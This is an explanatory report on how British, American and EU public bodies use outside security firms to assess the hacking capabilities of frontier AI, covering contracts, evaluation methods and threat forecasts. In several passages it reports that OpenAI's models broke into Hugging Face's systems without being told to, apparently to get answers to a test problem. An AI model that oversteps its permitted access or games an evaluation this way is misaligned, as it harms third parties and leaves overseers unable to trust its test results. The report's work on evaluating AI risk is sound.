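# How governments use outside firms to assess the hacking risks of frontier AI

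## Frontier AI, hacking and the bodies that assess the risk

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have become good at computer security, including hacking. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to assess these skills. The first of these bodies began with very few people who understood the technology, so it turned to outside firms: consultancies, security companies and research organisations that neither develop the models nor belong to the government that uses their work.

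### What an intrusion consists of

Breaking into a computer system usually takes several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, uses the term "cyberattack chain" for the whole sequence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the stages as reconnaissance, identifying vulnerabilities, developing the attack, executing it, maintaining access and carrying out the objective.

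Suppose some members of a rowing club want to put a rubber duck in a rival club's trophy cabinet. They walk past the rival boathouse on a few evenings and note who comes and goes. One of them notices that the side door doesn't latch properly in damp weather. They work out that lifting the handle and then pushing opens it, practise on a similar door at home, and go in on a wet day. Once inside, they unfasten a window so they can come back if the cabinet is locked, and then put the duck in the cabinet.

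The bad latch is a vulnerability, which in computing means a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines the word more widely, as "a flaw, feature or user error", which would also cover a key left under the mat. The lift-and-push is an exploit, meaning code or a sequence of actions that makes use of a vulnerability. If the door's maker doesn't yet know about the bad latch, so that no fix exists, the vulnerability is a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Even after the maker sends out a better latch, the door still opens in the rain until the club fits it, which is why old and well-publicised vulnerabilities remain useful to attackers. The attack chain is the whole sequence of steps, from the first evening stroll to the duck.

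An attack with several steps fails if any essential step fails, so a test of one skill is a poor guide to whether the whole attack would succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* criticises most evaluations for testing isolated skills rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. In the research it surveyed, AI systems tended to fail over long sequences of steps because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors.

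The number of stages in an attack is partly a matter of convention. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for ordinary organisations, lists four: survey, delivery, breach and affect. So a statement that a model "completed half the stages" means little unless the reader knows which list the tester used.

### Three ways a model can matter

A model can advise a person, who types a question, gets back an explanation or a piece of code, and does everything else. The relevant measure in this case is how much better people do with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model. An explanation that saves a professional ten minutes might be useless to a novice, or it might be what gets the novice started.

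A model can also do the work itself, as an agent. Developers connect it to tools, a memory and a computer through software called an agent harness. The model can then issue a command, read the result and choose the next command without waiting for anyone. A person still picks the target and the goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case from November 2025 in which an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

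A model can also do something that nobody asked for. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity abilities. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into machine learning company Hugging Face* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the models were trying to find answers to a test problem. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had stated that no one had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

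In February 2025, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament had already warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The statement drew on the previous year's edition of the same international report. European law also distinguishes the two, listing "cyber offence" and "loss of control" as separate large-scale risks. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites experts who say the Hugging Face case belongs under both headings.

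Criminal misuse of a model and misbehaviour by the model itself need different remedies and different tests. Closing criminals' accounts does not stop a model from misbehaving in its own developer's laboratory. Similarly, a test in which a model breaks into a practice network on instruction shows that it is able to do so, but finding out how often it would do so uninstructed requires a different kind of study.

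### Why the same skills serve attack and defence

An AI system that can find software flaws can help attackers or defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two defensive uses. Google used an AI agent, Big Sleep, to find a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others that nobody had planted. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes such capabilities as "inherently dual-use", since an agent that finds zero-days is useful to defenders but dangerous in anyone else's hands.

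Attackers and defenders don't necessarily gain equally from frontier AI. After finding a flaw, a defender has to fix it and install the fix on every affected machine. Defenders in critical sectors also hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack a standard method of quality assurance, but attackers don't. Developers can train a model to refuse requests that look like hacking, but defenders' requests often look the same, so overly broad refusals hurt the people they are meant to protect. Meanwhile, an attacker can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it offline, where no company can monitor its use.

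There is therefore a limit to what a government can learn from a capability test. A model that scores highly at finding software flaws could lead to safer software or to more break-ins. The outcome depends on who gets the model first and how fast the repairs go out, which are not properties of the model.

### The British Taskforce and its reasons for using outsiders

The oldest of the public bodies is Britain's AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces it to a Foundation Model Taskforce that began work in April 2023. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023 and published its first progress report the same day.

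The report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argues that someone other than the developers should do the testing. It says that an AI system that approaches human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that governments need technical evaluations to manage such risks. A "neutral third party" should develop these evaluations, it argues, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". This is an argument for the government's own research team. It shows that developers should not be the only examiners, but not that private firms should be among them.

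The government also had hardly anyone who could do the work. The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. When the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher: Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, and eight weeks before the first international AI Safety Summit, the Taskforce had a team with, by its own count, more than 50 years of collective experience.

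The Frontier AI Taskforce announced partnerships, including one with Trail of Bits, an American research and consulting firm, to work on risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI overlap. Heidy Khlaaf would lead the work. She specialised in evaluating and verifying software for safety-critical systems, and at OpenAI she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. The announcement did not include a price or a list of what the firm would deliver.

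The other partners worked on related questions. ARC Evals, a non-profit, assessed catastrophic risks from frontier systems and had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer. The Taskforce also named the research organisations RAND and Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help with social evaluations. Some of the people best able to examine the companies had worked with or for them, so their neutrality is open to question. Such ties would have been hard to avoid in 2023, when most of the relevant experience was in or around a handful of firms.

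### Changes of name and of powers

In November 2023, after the summit, the AI Safety Institute replaced the Taskforce. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Ten days later Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025). In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* records, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. AISI now gives its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

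The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, he complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security, but kept security testing of models among the centre's tasks. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in late September 2026, and the body is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of the organisation's published assessments carry an earlier name.

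CAISSI leads the government's unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and it lists cybersecurity first among the risks. It assesses both foreign and American models. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, its cyber team runs automated and human-assisted evaluations of vulnerability research and exploit development, and works with outside evaluators on methods. NIST reports that the centre also leads a taskforce on testing AI for national security, which drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026. Developers submit their models to CAISSI voluntarily, and the British Taskforce likewise relied on companies' commitments to give it access.

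The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs because it is a regulator. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Office began enforcing the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WSGR, the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its staff is small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 people, 38 of them in the AI safety team. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports it. The Office has the legal right to examine models but also needs people who know how to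 do it, and it faces a shortage of them, as the British did in 2023.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

The NCSC defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vulnerability with some harmful result. A test of an AI model measures at best part of what a threat could do. Governments and their contractors have therefore gathered several kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from using one kind to answer a question that requires another.

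Ministers want to know what attackers are likely to do with these models over the next year or two, and expert assessment addresses that question most directly. Experts can consider motives, money and the state of defences, which tests of a model don't measure. But their judgements go out of date quickly.

Short hacking tasks show whether a model has a particular skill. Many are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises in which the model must recover a hidden string of text. They are cheap and easy to repeat, but their results can overstate or understate a model's ability. One AI system came in the top 3% of a competition for secondary-school pupils in 2025 and then failed to solve any problems in a professional one. A model's score will be too high if the answers were in its training data and too low if the testers gave it a poor harness. Outside testers have reportedly drawn stronger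 hacking performance from some models than pre-release testing had found, which is a practical argument for using outsiders. In early 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks, test whether a model can combine the skills. The model has to find its own way from one stage of the attack to the next. If nobody is defending the simulated network, though, success is weak evidence that the model could breach a network with a competent security team.

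Experiments with human participants measure uplift directly by giving a model to only some of them and comparing how the two groups do. These experiments provide the relevant evidence for assessing a model as an adviser. The method is still unsettled, and NIST is accepting public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift until 22 February 2027.

Evidence from real software and real attacks shows whether AI abilities seen in the laboratory also work outside it, and whether criminals and states use them. But it is hard to tell what causes a rise in recorded attacks. AI may be helping attackers, or defenders may have got better at noticing attacks.

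Finally, there are the records of what models did during the tests. A model's score overstates its skill if it cheated to reach the right answer. If it left the test environment to get the answer, as OpenAI's model did in July 2026, the records are also evidence of how it behaves when nobody has told it to attack anyone, which a skill score doesn't measure.

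## What governments have bought from security firms

Governments have bought a good deal of this evidence from outside firms. Most of what the firms delivered is confidential, so the best public record of a purchase is often the contract notice, which a public body publishes after choosing a supplier. British notices give the supplier's name, the contract's value, some dates and a description that can be as short as a line or as long as half a page. These notices list eight contracts for work on AI and hacking that DSIT placed on behalf of AISI or the earlier Taskforce.

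A notice is good evidence that a department agreed to pay a certain firm roughly a certain sum. It is weaker evidence of what the work was, because the officials who fill in these forms have little reason to describe it carefully. DSIT (2025) filed a contract for hacking exercises under the standard code for surveillance systems and gave the supplier's address as "0 Divasidero street". DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a review of AISI's risk assessment methods, with weightings of 100 for technical merit and 100 for price. A search by keyword or category will miss some notices, so the list of eight may be too short.

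### The direct awards of 2023 and 2024

The oldest of the eight contracts is for the partnership with Trail of Bits that the Frontier AI Taskforce announced on 7 September 2023. DSIT signed it eleven days later, for £406,100 before VAT. Its title, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security*, suggests a study of the effects of AI hacking skills spreading around the world, but the description is "the development of structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities", which sounds like tests of models. The title also includes the label "Phase 1B, Month 2-3". There was presumably a Phase 1A and a first month, but the notice gives no cost for either.

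DSIT awarded the contract to Trail of Bits without letting other firms bid. British procurement law at the time allowed this where "competition is absent for technical reasons", and DSIT stated that only Trail of Bits could supply the services. Its only explanation was that the firm had "a unique capability". The form lists price as the only award criterion, which means little because there was only one tender.

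DSIT had a reasonable case for hurrying, since the first AI Safety Summit was six weeks away. But it did not use the same regulation's separate ground for extreme urgency. Instead, it claimed that nobody else could do the work, which could not be tested without a competition.

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published some of the results in an account of its approach to evaluations. It had worked with Trail of Bits to assess how much easier language models make it for a novice to carry out a cyberattack. The firm's experts divided an attack into stages and each stage into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or copying data out of the victim's network. They then scored the models on each task by comparing their performance with that of experts. They concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" on which the models of the day could make a novice more capable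 or faster. The scores rested on the experts' judgement, and the study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not measure how much the models helped novices.

The two-paragraph summary contains no scores, model names or full list of tasks. Its one example is a fake social media persona for spreading disinformation, which is quite different from breaking into a computer. The summary doesn't cover the spread of AI hacking skills between countries, the subject in the contract's title. It doesn't mention the contract, so only the firm, the topic and the dates connect the two. The government does not appear to have published a full report.

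The next supplier was Pattern Labs, an American company since renamed Irregular. DSIT (2024) describes the job as "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work". The price was initially £195,434. On 8 April 2024 DSIT raised it to £293,151, a 50% increase, and moved the end date to 25 April. The original price still appears further down the same page and in DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), a second notice for the same contract on another government website. The dates in the two notices also conflict, as one lists the work as starting on 1 February and the other lists the contract as concluded by DSIT on 9 February.

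DSIT again awarded the contract directly, and it reused its explanation for Trail of Bits word for word, changing only the name. Within five months, the department had said of two different firms that each was the only possible supplier of cyber evaluations. Those claims could both be true if the two jobs needed different skills, but the descriptions of the work are too short to show whether they did.

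### From advice to tests

Pattern Labs won a larger contract in September 2024, worth £459,000 over nine months and titled "Accessible Cyber Attacks". This time DSIT (2024) specified the work. The firm had to plan a suite of evaluations covering the AI capabilities that would signal a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse "compared to non-AI baselines", and justify the claim that the suite was comprehensive. It then had to write the evaluations as sets of specific questions and explain why each was a robust test of the relevant capability. It would also advise DSIT on how to use them and comment on the department's other evaluations.

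Comparing a model with non-AI baselines matters because a model that explains a well-known attack adds little if a search engine would find the same explanation. However, question sets test a model only as an adviser, not as an agent.

DSIT has also paid for tests of the safeguards that developers build into their models, including a £255,600 contract with Trail of Bits that appears in DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). According to PublicTechnology, a news site that covers government IT, the text of the £459,000 Pattern Labs contract deals largely with safeguard testing, which does not appear in the contract notice. The notice and PublicTechnology's account agree on the supplier, start date and approximate value, but have few deliverables in common. They also nearly agree on the length, which PublicTechnology gives as six months with a possible three-month extension. The contract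 text also provided for the firm's team to meet an AISI researcher weekly, so that the institute's staff could redirect the work as it progressed.

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, received £440,000 for another project that combined measuring hacking ability with work on safeguards. To measure hacking ability, DSIT wanted a series of "non-public" capture-the-flag scenarios, some testing particular skills and others arranged in sequence to imitate an attack from beginning to end. The project description doesn't give a separate amount for each part, so the spending on measuring hacking ability could be most of the £440,000 or much less. These details come from Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, a commercial tracker's copy of the notice, which gives no contract dates and spells the firm's name "Grey Swan".

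DSIT's next contract was entirely for tasks that a model could attempt. In December 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also studies animal welfare and global health, agreed to design and build capture-the-flag tasks for £545,000. Each task was meant to assess one ability that a model would need for an attack. DSIT called such tasks "a useful automated method", and much of their appeal is that nobody has to read and mark the answers. The department published the notice on 2 October 2025, ten months after the award and two days after the contract ended.

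In January 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises for people learning security, took on a six-month, £590,500 contract to build cyber ranges that imitate critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supply. The specification in the notice from DSIT (2025) matches almost word for word the one DSIT gave SpecterOps for ranges that imitate company networks.

### A specification in detail

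SpecterOps is an American firm that companies hire to attack their own networks and report the weaknesses. The contract notice (DSIT, 2025) lists it as "SpecOpsInc". The contract was worth £999,600 and ran from 13 March to 30 April 2025. DSIT wanted realistic networks and scenarios close to what an AI agent would have to do to attack an organisation from start to finish.

The supplier had to specify an environment that would work with Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. This compatibility lets AISI do the testing itself, on any model it has access to, long after the supplier has finished its work.

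SpecterOps also had to specify tasks inside that environment for a "scaffolded" model, meaning one in an agent harness. DSIT noted that the supplier did not need to build the agent. If each supplier had provided its own agent, a better score on one range might only have reflected better software around the model. With its own harness, AISI can hold that software constant, or improve it and run the old ranges again.

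DSIT required a solver for every task, meaning a worked solution that shows the task can be done. If every model AISI tests gets stuck at the same machine, the step may be very hard, or somebody may have mistyped a password while setting up the network and made the step impossible. In the second case, the scores don't measure the models' ability. Running the solver shows which explanation is right, and also whether the range still works after an update.

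The next item was an automated grader giving "details of the success of the model". A range needs a more detailed grader than a capture-the-flag task does, because an intrusion may have many steps, and a bare pass or fail would give the same mark to a model that never got started and one that failed at the very end. Automation also helps because models don't behave identically every time, so testers have to run the same task repeatedly to get a reliable figure. Paying an expert to watch each attempt would soon cost more than the range.

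DSIT also asked for "human baselines and estimates for the expertise level required", which would help a minister interpret a score. Someone who hasn't seen the network learns more from "the model got as far as a professional does in a day" than from "the model completed eleven steps". A baseline is much better evidence than an estimate because it comes from people attempting the task. An estimate can be the designer's own opinion of how hard the task is, and the designer already knows where everything is. The notice sets no minimum number of people, no level of experience and no time limit, so a supplier could have met the requirement with a large study or with two colleagues working for an afternoon.

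The last condition was secrecy: "The task details should not be tested on any model with logging." A company that runs a commercial model over the internet may keep records of users' conversations. If it later trains a model on those records, details of the range may be in the training data before the test begins. The condition would also have kept SpecterOps from trying out the range on most of the leading models. SpecterOps could show that the tasks were possible, but it would have had more trouble finding out whether they were much too easy or much too hard for the models AISI cared about.

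In the specification, DSIT didn't ask for people or software to defend the simulated network, although real companies usually have both. It may have settled that point in documents that the notice doesn't reproduce. The specification also omits the number of networks, so the prices can't be compared. SpecterOps received about 70% more than Hack The Box for a contract about a quarter as long, under nearly identical wording. It may have built more ranges or bigger ones, or just charged more.

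### Eighteen bids for one contract

On 1 July 2025 DSIT signed by far the largest of the eight contracts, with the British arm of Rethink Priorities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million, which is probably a ceiling. Eighteen organisations bid, thirteen of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the decision, price for 20% and social value (wider benefits to the community) for 10%. The supplier was to provide "high quality research and evaluations" on security risks from AI, their impact and ways to reduce them. This is nearly as vague as the one-line descriptions of early 2024, but a department can't easily specify the work in advance when it wants a partner for whatever comes up.

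With eighteen bidders, DSIT could no longer have argued that only one firm in the world could help. The change since 2023 probably has two causes. More organisations had learned to test AI models, partly by working for AISI and the developers. DSIT also bought mostly through a dynamic purchasing system from the £459,000 Pattern Labs contract onwards. This is an electronic list of approved suppliers that new firms can apply to join at any time.

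The purchases in between may have been less competitive than they appear. The notices for Pattern Labs, Hack The Box, SpecterOps and the capture-the-flag tasks use the standard wording "a mini-competition or direct purchase" from the list, which could mean either. All four give a closing date for bids, but so does the notice for the first Pattern Labs contract, which was a direct award. Bidding for that contract closed at 11:59 p.m. on the day DSIT chose the winner. Only the notice for the research partner shows how many firms took part, but it files the contract under awards "without prior publication of a call for competition", the heading also used for Trail of Bits.

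Direct awards continued. In October 2025 DSIT, AISI's parent department, paid SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk assessment methods, again on the ground that competition was absent for technical reasons. The sum is small, and there are reasons to choose a reviewer for expertise rather than price, but DSIT picked SaferAI without considering any other reviewer.

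### Adding up the British contracts

The eight contracts come to about £8.7 million, counting the amended price for Pattern Labs and the full £5 million for the research partner.

| Supplier | Work | Contract period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Spread of AI cyber capabilities | Signed September 2023 | £406,100 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice | February to April 2024 | £293,151 |
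| Pattern Labs | "Accessible Cyber Attacks" | September 2024 to June 2025 | £459,000 |
| Gray Swan | Capture-the-flag scenarios and agent safeguards | Not given | £440,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | Capture-the-flag tasks | December 2024 to September 2025 | £545,000 |
| Hack The Box | Ranges imitating infrastructure | January to June 2025 | £590,500 |
| SpecterOps | Ranges imitating company networks | March to April 2025 | £999,600 |
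| Rethink Priorities UK | Research on cyber and autonomous capabilities | From July 2025 | Up to £5,000,000 |
| Total | | | £8,733,351 |

The total is only a rough guide to what Britain has spent on this work. More than half of it is the maximum value of the research partner contract, which DSIT may never reach. Using that contract's initial estimate instead lowers the total to £6.2 million. The contract also covers autonomous capabilities (what a model can do without supervision), and the notice doesn't give the share for cyber. At least two of the other contracts also paid for work on safeguards. Some of the values exclude VAT, while others don't indicate whether they include it.

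Other omissions make the figure too low. It leaves out the earlier phase of the Trail of Bits work and anything DSIT hasn't published yet. Publication can be slow, and the SpecterOps notice came out eight weeks after the contract had ended. By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute counted 22 partner organisations. Only Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs had a cyber contract on this list, though many of the others no doubt worked on different risks or without pay. The list also excludes later spending, such as the £348,959 that DSIT (2026) records for RAND Europe, a research institute, to develop ways of identifying and monitoring the risks of putting AI systems into critical infrastructure. That contract ran from January to July 2026 and is more about dependence on AI than about hacking with it.

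The sums DSIT committed were small for a question of national security, at least in order of magnitude. Excluding the research partner, it committed about £3.7 million to seven contracts, which bought an expert study, a stock of short hacking tasks and at least two families of simulated networks.

### What the notices leave out

None of the notices includes results. They don't name the models AISI meant to test or give the number of tasks it received. They also don't show whether AISI was satisfied with the work or used it, or whether the "human baselines" it contracted for were any good. The notices don't list the suppliers' other clients, some of which may be AI developers.

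AISI defended part of this secrecy in its 2024 account. It said that it keeps details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", and that it planned to publish a selection of results. This is a convincing reason to withhold the contents of a test, and the same reason DSIT didn't want SpecterOps to show its tasks to models that log. It is a less convincing reason to withhold the circumstances of a test, because AISI could publish how many people attempted a range, and how experienced they were, without helping any model to pass it. When AISI introduced its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 models and had, by its own account, shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies.

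### The European tender

The European Commission bought outside help through a single tender with six lots. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000. Five lots each cover one kind of risk. The second covers cyber offence and has a budget of about €2 million. The other four cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. The sixth lot pays for software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents.

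The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice lists the same tasks for each of the risk lots. The contractor first runs workshops with the Commission's AI Office to work out how a model might cause harm, which scenarios deserve attention and at what threshold a capability becomes worrying. It then builds new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" and fits existing public ones into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. The AI Office can order more complicated studies when needed, including uplift studies, and receives regular briefings on new models and incidents.

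The order of these tasks improves on the early British purchases, because a threshold chosen before the test makes an awkward result harder to explain away. The published descriptions of DSIT's contracts include nothing equivalent, though AISI may have set its own thresholds. The difference is probably due to the AI Office being a regulator. A company that it orders to change a model or restrict its availability will want to know why the score was too high. The Commission cites the articles of the AI Act that give it these powers as the reason for the tender.

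The winner of the cyber lot doesn't seem to have announced itself, though winners of other lots have. In February 2026 FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, announced that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its consortium includes SaferAI, which reviewed AISI's methods and is now also helping the EU to develop its own. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced that it had won the sociotechnical lot. The winner of the cyber lot may have stayed quiet deliberately, since a firm that holds secret hacking tests has reason not to advertise, or it may simply not have written a press release.

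The European Commission's AI Office has technical staff of its own as well as contractors. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying that most people in the Office's AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission evidently wants more expertise than these staff and the contractors provide. Its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes plans for a further call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which would cover cybersecurity and start work in 2027. One stated aim is to "foster homegrown expertise".

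### American agreements

The United States has relied more on agreements than on purchases. NIST gives CAISI the job of establishing "voluntary agreements" with private developers and evaluators, wording that dates from the U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 announcement.

The centre gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and reported that the centre had renegotiated the older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities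 the safeguards would otherwise block. No security firm could sell the government such a version, because only the developer has it. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other parts of government taking part.

Governments can bring in outside skill through agreements with evaluators. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, announced in February 2025 that the American institute had chosen it as its first outside evaluator. Developers could volunteer their models for its tests and decide whether to share the results with the government. In the British arrangement, by contrast, AISI owns and runs the test. Developers that can withhold results will be tempted to share only the good ones. Scale AI also has a potential conflict of interest, because it tests models from the kind of companies that buy its other services.

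NIST also lists a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for working with data that its owners can't share openly. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, facilities and equipment to such an agreement, but not money. The centre does pay for some outside work. SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's consortium, mentions an earlier award from the centre for evaluations of biological threats. But voluntary agreements don't require a contract notice and usually have no price, so there is no American total to compare with the British £8.7 million.

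## Expert assessments of the threat

The oldest contract on the British list, with Trail of Bits, was for expert judgement, and most published accounts of what attackers might do with AI rely on the same kind of evidence. Its great advantage is that experts can consider threats nobody has tested. No government will let a researcher test whether criminals with a frontier model could black out a city, but an analyst who knows how power companies run their networks can give a reasoned opinion. That opinion may be a good reason to take the threat seriously, but it can't establish how large the threat is, because when qualified analysts disagree there is often no measurement to decide between them.

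### The range of threats

On 24 January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, its first assessment of the subject. The assessment combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. It sorts attackers into three groups and estimates how much AI would help each over the following two years.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
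|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving between machines inside the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

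(On the NCSC's scale, "moderate uplift" is less than plain "uplift".)

Deception was the main worry in 2024, because language models can write convincing emails without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give fraudsters away. Two years later, the evidence of AI's effect was still strongest for deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates AI as very likely to have contributed to the growth in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or access) and deepfakes. It rates AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords as limited and probably secondary to other causes.

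By May 2025 the NCSC had shifted its attention to software flaws. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* describes the most significant development as AI that helps attackers find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and the NCSC expected AI to shorten that interval further. It also expected harm to critical infrastructure, especially industrial control equipment with weak security. It noted that organisations were connecting AI systems to their data and machinery, which gives attackers new targets.

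Experts differ over which attackers deserve the most attention. The NCSC expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It also expected skilled criminals to package AI tools and sell them to novices. AI developers concentrate on novices. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety policies typically set two cyber thresholds, one for models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that can complete an attack alone. The policies generally have no threshold for models that help skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum accepts that these groups may be able to do the most harm.

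Some of this disagreement may come from people picturing different attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that assessors often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. He proposes that, before testing a model, they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An assessor who writes only "a novice" could mean a teenager acting alone or a fraud gang with an office and paid staff.

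### The NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC states probabilities using a yardstick shared by British intelligence analysts. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35%, and "a remote chance" 5% or less.

In January 2024 it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI in the meantime. The May 2025 assessment, with a horizon of 2027, includes these judgements:

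- AI will almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and so attacks more frequent and intense.
- AI tools will highly likely give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into systems.
- There is a realistic possibility that critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences don't improve or improve too slowly.
- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely, and skilled people will have to stay involved.

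The NCSC is most confident in the judgements that would be hardest to prove wrong. Its judgement that AI will make parts of an intrusion "more effective", for example, would be correct even if AI only slightly improved phishing emails. A minister deciding whether to spend £10 million or £1 billion on defence would learn from these judgements that the threat is growing, but not by how much. The NCSC's best forecast was probably its warning that "technical surprise is likely".

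On 30 March 2026 the NCSC published *Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI*, a warning based on test results. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises it. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress through a realistic simulated attack on a company. By early 2026 the best one completed more than half of it, and a full attempt cost about £65, but no public model finished. The models did badly at tasks such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and defenders could detect their activity fairly easily.

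Long forecasts are harder when the technology is speeding up. In April 2026 the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about AI and cyberattacks. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* repeats an AISI finding that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Over two years, capabilities would grow eightfold at the older rate and 64-fold at the newer one.

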